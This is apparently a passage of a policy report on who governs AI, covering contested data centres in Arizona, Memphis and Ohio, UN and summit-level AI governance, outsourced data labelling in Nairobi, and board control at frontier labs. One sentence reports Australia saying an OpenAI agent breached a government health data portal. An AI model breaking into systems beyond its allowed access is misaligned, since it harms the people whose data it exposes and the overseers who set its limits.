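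| Water supply | A city, or a state agency if the developer drills wells | Through the council, if the city supplies the water |
| Air permit | A state or local environmental agency | Usually comments and a hearing |
| Tax relief | State legislators or local councils | Mostly through elections |

Officials who sign a confidentiality agreement promise not to reveal the developer's plans, so residents may learn of a project only after officials and the developer have discussed it for months. Pima County in Arizona tightened its policy on these agreements after a dispute over a data centre called Project Blue, according to *New 160-acre data center proposed in Sahuarita* (Cree, 2026).

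Unfamiliar company names also make projects harder to follow. On 3 November 2026, *Largest data center proposal in Arizona heads to Cochise County* (KJZZ, 2026) announced the first public meeting on a data centre campus and named the developer as Tombstone Resources. Three days later, *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona* (Migoya, 2026) identified SpaceX as the company behind it.

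Zoning rules set what owners may build where, and largely determine whether residents get a hearing. Until Pima County paused new projects in the autumn of 2026, a developer could build a data centre on some industrial land without a public hearing or a vote by the county's elected supervisors (KJZZ, *Pima County hears public input on proposed data center rules*, 2026). Arizona's property laws also make it hard to refuse a project that existing zoning allows. The county's draft rules would confine data centres larger than 25 acres to about 2.3% of its land and require two hearings and the supervisors' approval.

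Developers can also start building before the hearings take place. In New Mexico, more than 4,000 workers had nearly finished the buildings of Project Jupiter, a data centre for the software company Oracle, before the state held its hearing on the air permit for the plant that would power them. KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) gives 7 December as the new date for the hearing. The state can still refuse the permit, but officials may find that harder once the campus is finished and needs electricity. The delay has also helped opponents, because new modelling requested by agency staff showed pollutant concentrations twice as high as the developers' earlier figures.

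### Project Blue outside Tucson

The developer Beale Infrastructure planned Project Blue for 290 acres of desert outside Tucson's city limits. In the summer of 2025 a new group, the No Desert Data Center Coalition, mobilised hundreds of people against it. In August the Tucson City Council voted unanimously to have no involvement with the project, which meant the city would not annex the land or supply water. Without the council's consent, Beale could not use the city's treated wastewater for cooling.

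The council had no power over land outside the city, however, and Beale found another route:

- In December 2025 Beale and Pima County renewed their agreement. Beale promised to cool the computers with air and to secure water rights from the state.
- On 10 December the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, approved a contract for Tucson Electric Power to supply the site.
- On Christmas Eve the county completed the sale of the land.
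- In January 2026 the state approved permits for two wells.
- In April contractors began clearing the site.

Beale says it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028, according to *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026).

The refusal changed the project. Beale now plans a sealed cooling system that it would refill every five to ten years. It expects to use 17 to 22 acre-feet of water a year, about as much as two or three restaurants, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*. But its permits allow 96.5 acre-feet, over four times the higher estimate, and the water will be groundwater instead of treated wastewater. Air cooling often needs more energy, so the opponents may have reduced the project's water use but increased its energy use.

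Much of the remaining risk falls on people who pay electricity bills. Tucson Electric Power expects to supply about 286 megawatts to the site by 2028, roughly what it takes to cool 57,000 homes. KGUN 9's *Arizona Attorney General challenges OK of TEP energy deal for 'Project Blue'* reports that the state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, challenged the contract because it lets the utility and the developer set rates outside the public process. She warned of "massive price hikes". Tucson's residents could therefore pay for a project that their council refused. They have some influence over the commission that regulates the utility, because Arizonans elect its members. In November voters chose two Democrats, breaking a long Republican hold on the commission, according to KJZZ's *SpaceX is behind proposed data center in Cochise County* (2026).

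Opponents had less success in court. A judge rejected the coalition's claim that the county had tried to hide the purpose of the rezoning, according to KGUN 9's *Land prep begins for Project Blue construction*. The coalition planned to appeal.

Meanwhile, Beale had applied to build in Marana, a town northwest of Tucson. More than 50 people signed up to speak at a hearing that lasted over four hours. The council voted unanimously to rezone about 600 acres, with one member absent because his family owned part of the land. ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward* describes opponents with signs and supporters in orange safety vests who spoke about construction jobs. The vote is weak evidence that the council ignored the public, because the speakers disagreed and nobody had polled the town.

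### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's xAI built two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, to train and run its chatbot Grok. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, says the company could not get enough electricity from the local grid and turned to gas turbines. xAI ran as many as 35 turbines at Colossus 1, and the NAACP said they had no permits. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*, xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15 despite residents' objections about air quality.

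For Colossus 2, the company put its turbines about a mile away in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. The turbines stood on flatbed trailers, and Mississippi regulators said portable turbines needed no permit, so residents did not get the usual chance to comment. Memphis residents who live near the plant are affected by it but have no vote in Mississippi, the kind of mismatch the all-affected principle is meant to identify.

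The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens take polluters to court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), the complaint counts at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. It estimates that each year they could emit:

- about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog
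- 580 tons of carbon monoxide
- 180 tons of fine particles
- 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer

The NAACP has also given much higher figures, including more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, perhaps because the plant has grown. By late November it had over 50 turbines without federal permits, according to a Reuters investigation cited in KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026). The emissions figures are the plaintiffs' estimates of what the plant could emit, and they don't measure how much pollution residents breathed or how many fell ill. The people most exposed live in mainly Black neighbourhoods that already have high rates of respiratory disease, according to the complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'*.

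The federal government sided with the company. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, claiming that the department alone could end such suits. It argued that the data centre was vital to national security because the Pentagon uses a version of Grok for intelligence and targeting, as Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports. Judge Debra Brown rejected the request on 19 October and did not consider the security concerns relevant. The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department can end the suit, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

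On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She had not yet decided whether to order xAI to stop running them. Mississippi had meanwhile allowed the company to run them for a year without permits.

The lawsuit may still give residents real influence, but only after the turbines have run for many months. Opponents in Tucson had an advantage over those in Memphis because Beale needed something from Tucson's council. xAI supplied its own electricity, so it needed less from officials residents could vote out.

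### The November 2026 ballots

Opponents did best where they could put the question directly to voters. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. Other counts differ slightly. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found that voters chose limits in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* puts the count at 44 of 47, with two still undecided.

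The totals probably differ partly because the sources counted different things. A town can vote on several measures at once, as Wilmington, Ohio, did when it rejected four zoning changes, and some totals may include votes from earlier in the year. All the counts show only one defeat for the opponents, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for certain industrial projects.

Many of the measures limit data centres without banning them. A common one in the Midwest caps a facility's power at 25 megawatts. In practice this rules out large AI projects, since each of the two sites in Marana would need at least 550 megawatts. Trenton, Ohio, passed such a cap with 80% of the vote. In Piqua, voters banned data centres and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta.

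More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and 77% of voters opposed data centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Where citizens began the measure, residents could choose the question as well as vote on it, which neither the companies' surveys nor the British consultation allowed. Lawyers in Conserve Ohio, a statewide coalition, helped more than a dozen communities write their initiatives. In Arnstein's terms, the voters held citizen power, at least over that one decision.

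The results also count against a simple claim that the wealthy get their way. Technology companies and their allies lost 40 of 41 measures, despite outspending the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, a campaign group cited by Mother Jones. The group has an interest in that comparison, but even if the advantage was much smaller, the companies and their allies got little for their money.

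The results in these towns overstate how often an average town would refuse a data centre, because organisers are more likely to put a measure on the ballot where people already dislike a project. National polls suggest that an average town might still refuse quite often. A Heatmap survey in August found that 75% of the public opposed data centre development in their communities, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

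Most measures came too late for projects that already had approval. State laws often protect these projects through vested rights, which let an owner rely on permission already granted. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) predicts that projects with permits in the state will go ahead largely as planned. The restrictions may help some of the companies that voters meant to restrain, because their existing sites will face less competition and could charge higher rents.

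### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, offer an explanation of why consultation so often changes little. They call it the "legibility trap", borrowing from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify society into categories that officials can manage. The trap works in three steps:

1. An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it needs records.
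2. It decides what to record before anyone speaks, such as attendance, coded comments or concerns about privacy.
3. The objections that would constrain it most, such as a demand not to use a system at all, do not fit these categories and disappear from the record.

The agency can then truthfully say it consulted the public. If Pandey and Saxena are right, friendlier meetings won't help, because the agency has already set the categories.

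A study of 22 documents covers three cases in which American public bodies used AI or surveillance technology. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials use software to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county says it held six meetings about the project, but its evaluation names staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge as participants, and none of these families. The official records do not show that the designers considered the objection that the software treats poverty as a sign of maltreatment.

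In Detroit, residents spent years opposing the police's use of facial recognition. The activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilman answered that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the technology's contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that he treated her objection as one preference to weigh against another.

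Oakland, California, did better. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering advice from a civilian commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions behind this partial success:

- a power to refuse, written into law beforehand
- an oversight body independent of the agency
- a burden of proof on the agency
- yearly reviews

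Even there, the commission's volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents.

The study shows fairly well what the records leave out, but it explains less well why the public lost. If an official heard an objection, understood it and disagreed, the record could look much the same. The Detroit councilman may simply have cared more about crime victims. The three cases also can't show how common the pattern is, because Pandey and Saxena chose them to illustrate different versions of it.

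Their cases do not include data centres, but Pima County is a close match. By October the county had received between 1,200 and 1,500 comments on its draft zoning rules, most of which simply opposed data centres. Its chief zoning inspector asked people for evidence-backed recommendations on matters such as noise and distance from neighbouring homes. Staff planned to send the planning commission the comments supported by sound research. A resident who wrote only "don't build it" would have had little effect on the rules. But Arizona law restricts the county's power to refuse data centres, so the state's legislators may have done more than the county's record-keeping to exclude that answer.

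The ballot measures fit the theory better than they first appear to. Residents won by using a legal power that predated the dispute and did not depend on the council's goodwill. A ballot also lets residents vote "no", and a cap of 25 megawatts turns a general objection into a rule officials can enforce.

Tucson fits Pandey and Saxena's theory less well, because its council voted against a data centre, as opponents had asked, without a referendum to force it. The case does not meet their test for disproving the theory, which requires a public AI system that a community controls through participatory design alone, without outside legal authority. But it suggests that elected officials can act on outright opposition when enough voters care about the issue.

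### Jobs, taxes and national need

Supporters argue that towns that refuse data centres give up money and jobs. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation puts past and planned investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, promises Cochise County between $34 million and $103 million a year in extra tax revenue. Even the lower figure could be a lot of money for a rural county. But the higher figure is three times the lower, so residents cannot tell how much they would receive, and a tax break could reduce either amount.

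Most of the jobs are temporary. KGUN 9's *Data center moves forward* reports that Beale expects the first phase in Marana to bring 4,200 construction jobs and 400 permanent ones. Local builders still have good reason to want several years of work close to home, and a town may value 400 permanent jobs. But the developers' forecasts need checking. Oracle nearly tripled its estimate of Project Jupiter's effect on New Mexico's economy, from $4.7 billion to $13 billion, while still seeking the project's power supply.

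A town will find it harder to assess the argument that the country needs more computing power. If it does, and every town refuses a data centre because it would bear the noise and pollution while others enjoyed the benefits, local votes could leave the country with less computing power than most Americans want. That is a stronger reason to compensate host towns or choose sites through a national process than to exempt a company from air permits, because a data centre can serve the army and still have pollution controls.

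Pandey and Saxena report that some states have gone further and overridden local review, but they do not name the states. This removes the step at which residents have had the most influence, though it may make sense for a project with regional benefits.

### Where refused projects go

A local refusal does not by itself reduce the number of data centres, because a developer needs only one town to agree. Suppose ten towns would suit a project and each has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so the developer finds a site 89% of the time. If each town has a 95% chance of refusing, the developer finds one only 40% of the time. Refusals therefore start to limit construction when nearly every suitable town refuses. The No Desert Data Center Coalition has travelled around the country to share its methods, which could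 lead more towns to refuse.

So far, the evidence points mostly to changed plans and delays. Project Blue kept its site but changed its cooling system. Pinal County, also in Arizona, rejected a proposed campus called La Osa, but SpaceX's project in Cochise County would be twice as large and use six gigawatts, enough for a million more homes than Arizona has. This shows how little one county's decision limits the total amount built, although nothing suggests that SpaceX chose Cochise County because Pinal County had refused another developer's project. Within a week of its first public meeting in Cochise County, SpaceX also announced a $24 billion data centre and gas project in Texas.

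The Cochise County planning commission was due to vote on the project on 9 December. If a majority approved, it could go to the state's regulators without a vote by the elected supervisors, unless they appealed. Musk had already named the project Colossus 3 and published a construction timetable.

Statewide rules would be harder for developers to avoid than local ones. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, far more than the 18 communities that voted could stop. Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts across the state, and hopes to put it to voters in 2027. Developers could still build elsewhere, but they would lose a state with cheap land and plentiful power. If the supply of computing power grew more slowly, that would affect companies far from Ohio, including rivals of the firm that wanted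 to build. SpaceX, for example, leases its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, which trains Claude there.

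## Countries without a seat in international AI governance

Most national governments have less leverage over AI companies than voters in Ohio, where the companies want to build. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15% and all other countries share 10%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). American and Chinese companies also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Other governments can try to influence those companies through international agreements, but most took no part in the early agreements.

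### Seven initiatives and 118 absent countries

The usual figure for this absence comes from an advisory body that the UN formed in 2023. For its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body chose seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the UN's 193 members had endorsed each one:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (2019)
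- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven. Another 118 countries belonged to none.

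| UN regional group | Members | Members in none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The seven countries that belonged to everything in the sample are the members of the G7. The sample included a G7 statement, so no other country could have belonged to everything. The 118 countries that had endorsed nothing in the sample, three-fifths of the world's governments, are a more informative finding, because a single endorsement was enough to keep a country off that list.

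The advisory body left out the UN's own documents on AI, such as a 2021 recommendation on ethics by its cultural agency, UNESCO, and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Nearly every country had accepted these. The 118 countries were therefore absent from the groups outside the UN, but not from every discussion of AI.

Some governments that signed may also have had no effect on the text. The advisory body's best evidence that absence mattered is its finding that the major initiatives contained relatively little about subjects important to some regions, including access to computing power, help with building AI capacity and the use of AI in war. Absence may not be the only reason for these gaps, since governments with large armies might have avoided discussing the use of AI in war whichever countries took part.

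In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel repeated the figure as if it still held, writing that 118 countries are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance. That same month, 163 countries sent delegations to a UN meeting on the subject. Only 75 countries belonged to at least one of the seven initiatives, so at least about 88 of the 118 must have attended.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

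Governments have held a series of AI summits since 2023, when Britain hosted the first. The host decides whom to invite and largely sets the theme.

| Summit | Governments that signed | Notable refusals | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among those attending | Agreement that frontier AI could cause serious harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement | China | Plans to define severe risks; safety promises from 16 companies |
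| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | United States, United Kingdom | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | None by the United States, China or the United Kingdom | Voluntary statement on spreading AI's benefits |

None of these texts is legally binding. In Paris, US Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity and did not adequately address national security. Both countries signed the New Delhi text, which required little of them.

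The number of signatures grew as the texts focused less on the dangers of frontier models. Newcomers may have gained a seat once less was at stake, but the change of subject may also reflect their influence. India, the first developing country to host one of these summits, put more emphasis in its agenda on access and development, which the advisory body had listed among the neglected topics.

The Bletchley governments also commissioned a regular review of the science. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of its advisory panel. The panel connected more governments to the science than the G7 did, but still left out most countries.

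### A panel of forty scientists

The UN created its own scientific panel in August 2025, along with an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) excludes military AI from the work of both and sets out how the UN chooses the panel:

1. The Secretary-General publishes criteria and invites candidates, who must disclose their conflicts of interest. Governments may nominate people.
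2. He recommends 40 of them, balancing expertise, region and gender. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.
3. The General Assembly appoints them for three years.

IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* lists the nationalities of the people chosen in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight members, a fifth of the panel, come from African countries, although these countries make up more than a quarter of the UN's member states.

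The United States demanded a recorded vote on appointments to the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

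The United States lost the vote, but this had very little effect on it. The panel may publish evidence but not prescribe policy, so its reports don't oblige any government to change anything. Members act in a personal capacity, so two Americans serve on the panel despite their government's objection, and a country with a citizen on the panel doesn't have a representative there.

The panel's two co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The rules require one co-chair from a developing country, so the UN has widened the leadership somewhat. But Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report and helped to draft the EU's code of practice, so one scientist still has a leading part in three separate processes.

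The panel could help governments that cannot assess frontier models themselves, including most rich countries' governments. But its members warn that even government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants, but these may include people who came for the other AI events in Geneva that week.

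According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. It was therefore represented at a much lower level than the countries that sent ministers.

Participation in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance was fairly broad. Its chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, spent six months before the meeting consulting governments, companies and campaigners, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half came from Asia and Africa. The organisers also asked how they should structure the Dialogue, which gave participants some chance to influence the agenda.

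The meeting's only formal output was a summary by the two chairs. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page sets out. In brief:

- AI promises benefits, which governments must weigh against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
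- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly anyone would disagree with these statements, so they are little evidence of whose preferences would win in a conflict. The one real difference in the consultations was that governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

Funding is a better test of whether poorer governments got what they wanted. In 2024 the advisory body estimated that AI capacity-building would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023, and recommended a global fund. Two years later, the scientific panel still described the fund as a proposal. In its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told the meeting that governments had to back their commitments with financing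 and measurable progress.

Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, object that the UN has no authority to turn such discussions into enforceable commitments. They also criticise the assumption that poor countries mainly need more AI, because it does not address who profits from the AI or whether it works. They are right about enforcement, but countries can still use a non-binding meeting to prepare a later agreement. Other civil society groups complained of limited opportunities to talk directly with governments, according to CADE's *Civil society groups call for more inclusive approach to global AI governance*.

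The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. This time the chairs must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a review of the UN's broader digital agreement. The General Assembly may then decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue, which has no mandate to meet after the New York session.

### Chips, models and a hotline

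Governments that control something scarce have made more consequential decisions without consulting the other 190 or so governments. At each of several steps in making AI chips, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. Nvidia in the United States designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies the machines that print their finest patterns.

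Since October 2022 the United States has used this position to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, and has changed the rules several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a worldwide rule that would have let 18 allies buy chips almost freely while capping purchases by most other countries, which have no vote in American elections. The Trump administration cancelled the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

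The US government can also affect access to the models themselves. In the summer of 2026 it put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, then wanted assurances that they would keep access to American frontier models, according to a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

The United States and China have begun to deal with some AI risks between themselves. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing described an exchange on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

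In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his government had established the dialogue with China and expected to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. His remarks, quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, do not mention that a round of talks had taken place. The agreement has therefore produced a commitment to talk, like the UN's, but between the two governments best able to act on what they hear.

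The planned US-China channel for AI incident warnings leaves out other countries that such incidents can affect. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, expects an AI agent breaking into websites in the US or China to be one trigger for a warning. But VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals. Australia is a close American ally and may well hear of such incidents by other routes. A country without that relationship would have no right to a warning under the bilateral agreement.

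### A seat without power, and power without a seat

A seat lets a government speak and perhaps vote. Bargaining power is the ability to withhold something others need, and a government can have either without the other.

Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people, has a citizen on the scientific panel, and its ambassador will co-chair the 2027 Dialogue. The ambassador will help choose the topics and draft the summary, which gives the country real influence over the agenda. But if Saint Kitts and Nevis objected to the release of a frontier model, it would have almost nothing to withhold from the developer.

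Nobody can currently build frontier AI at scale without advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them. But Taiwan isn't a UN member, so it cannot send a delegation to the Dialogue, and the advisory body doesn't count it even among the absent countries. In Pax Silica, 24 members signed the declaration, while Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The UN panel's list of chokepoints places TSMC in "East Asia" and does not name Taiwan.

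New international AI groups can include more countries without giving them much power. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and presents as open to countries that want to build their own AI. But no Western countries and few African ones took part, and some experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the organization was mostly for show. They were also unsure what Pax Silica had to offer its members. Countries might gain more by pooling computing power, data and money, as the UN panel suggests, because a group with its own models would depend less on either superpower.

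Large companies have gained seats that most countries lack. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had a working lunch with G7 leaders in France in June 2026. The hosts involved only five countries from outside the G7 in the summit's discussions: Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. The next month, a new commission under the UN's telecommunications agency held its first meeting, with the heads of Nvidia and Amazon among its roughly 44 members. Like the companies' meetings with British ministers, these examples show that companies had access, but not what they obtained from it.

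### Data workers in Nairobi

A seat for a government does not necessarily help its people either. Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration, so it is not among the 118 absent countries. But workers in Nairobi had already helped make OpenAI's models safer, on terms they had little chance to influence.

In January 2023 Time reported, based on internal documents and interviews, that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that a filter could learn to recognise them. The roughly three dozen workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Workers told Time that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and all four it interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

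Sama disputed parts of this account. It said that workers had to label 70 passages a shift, that they could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered its other costs. The pay was close to the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, so some workers may have had no better offer. The four interviews show that some people suffered psychological harm from work that protected users elsewhere from the same material, but they cannot show how common that harm was.

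OpenAI decided what it needed labelled, its contractor Sama set the conditions, and the workers in Kenya could accept the job or leave. A seat for Kenya at a summit would help them only if its government brought up their working conditions there and could get the companies to change them. Kenya could also regulate the work at home, but the companies might then move it to a cheaper country, just as developers take a data centre elsewhere when a town refuses it.

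Many more people are affected as users. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local conditions. A filter that recognises American bank fraud might miss a mobile money scam in Swahili. Countries that rely on foreign models can gain access to AI but lose practical control over its safeguards, a milder version of the "data-colonies" that Harari predicted.

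### The case for small groups

Small groups can agree more quickly. Suppose each government has a 98% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, and all of them must accept it. Two governments would then agree 96% of the time, the 28 at Bletchley Park 57%, and all 193 UN members only 2%. The UN can avoid the need for unanimity by voting, as it did on the panel, but a majority in the General Assembly cannot make the United States restrict its companies.

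The distribution of computing power also favours agreements among small groups. An enforceable agreement between the United States and China would cover about 90% of the capacity in the largest clusters, with all other countries holding the remaining 10%. If the aim is to prevent an accident with the next frontier model, waiting for countries that cannot build one to join could delay an agreement and add little control.

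The advisory body answered that limits on AI will hold only if countries everywhere accept them. It noted that advanced systems are becoming more expensive, but any given system gets cheaper with time, so a capability that only two countries have today will later spread to others. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), people in any country can run it and remove its safeguards. An agreement between the United States and China would then cover much less of the risk.

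Excluded governments also want to help write the rules, but many small groups only let them sign later. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, Uruguay's representative called for frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance. A country that joins the OECD's principles after others have written them has had no say in the text. The advisory body doubted that opening existing agreements to new members would bring in enough countries quickly enough to keep up with the spread of AI.

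The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. Two governments could set up an emergency hotline in weeks, and including 191 others from the start would probably delay it. Rules on who gets chips, whose languages developers test and who pays for training also affect countries that don't build advanced AI, and speed is a weaker reason to exclude them from those decisions. The United States and China could also share warnings with other governments without giving each one a veto.

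Even a group of two would depend on the companies for information. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to share. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and they make many decisions about safeguards and release internally, before any government has anything to report.

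## Who decides how fast frontier AI is built

American law does not require a company to get anyone's permission before it trains a larger AI model. Managers usually decide when to start training and when to release the model. The board of directors can overrule or replace them, so formal control belongs to whoever chooses the board.

| Company | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors and can remove them |
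| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, whose special shares carry most of the votes |
| Google | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold about half the votes in the parent company |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX |

Zuckerberg owns well under a fifth of Meta, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, so the other shareholders together could not outvote him if he wanted Meta to build a larger model.

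Anthropic designed its Trust to give people who don't profit from speed a say over the company. But under the terms it described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Many more investors now have an interest in how independent the Trust remains, because Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The listing raised $81.3 billion, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls it the largest stock market debut in history.

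A board with formal control over a company may also be unable to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Governments have some power over releases but very little over training. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to disclose information, not to get permission. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model in the EU, and the US administration held up Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

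### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company to attract investors, but the nonprofit controlled the company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and any profit above the cap on investors' returns would go to the nonprofit.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. The company would become a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would hold shares and fund work in health, education and science.

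A coalition of Californian charities and community groups asked the state's attorney general to protect the assets OpenAI had built up as a charity. Twelve former employees told a federal court that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that the company had cited this control when recruiting staff. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, examined OpenAI's restructuring plan.

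In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. The attorneys general let the revised plan go ahead that October.

| | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | The nonprofit would lose it | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors |
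| Power over releases | None for the nonprofit | A committee of the Foundation can halt a release on safety grounds |
| Caps on investors' profits | Abolished | Abolished |

The Foundation received 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

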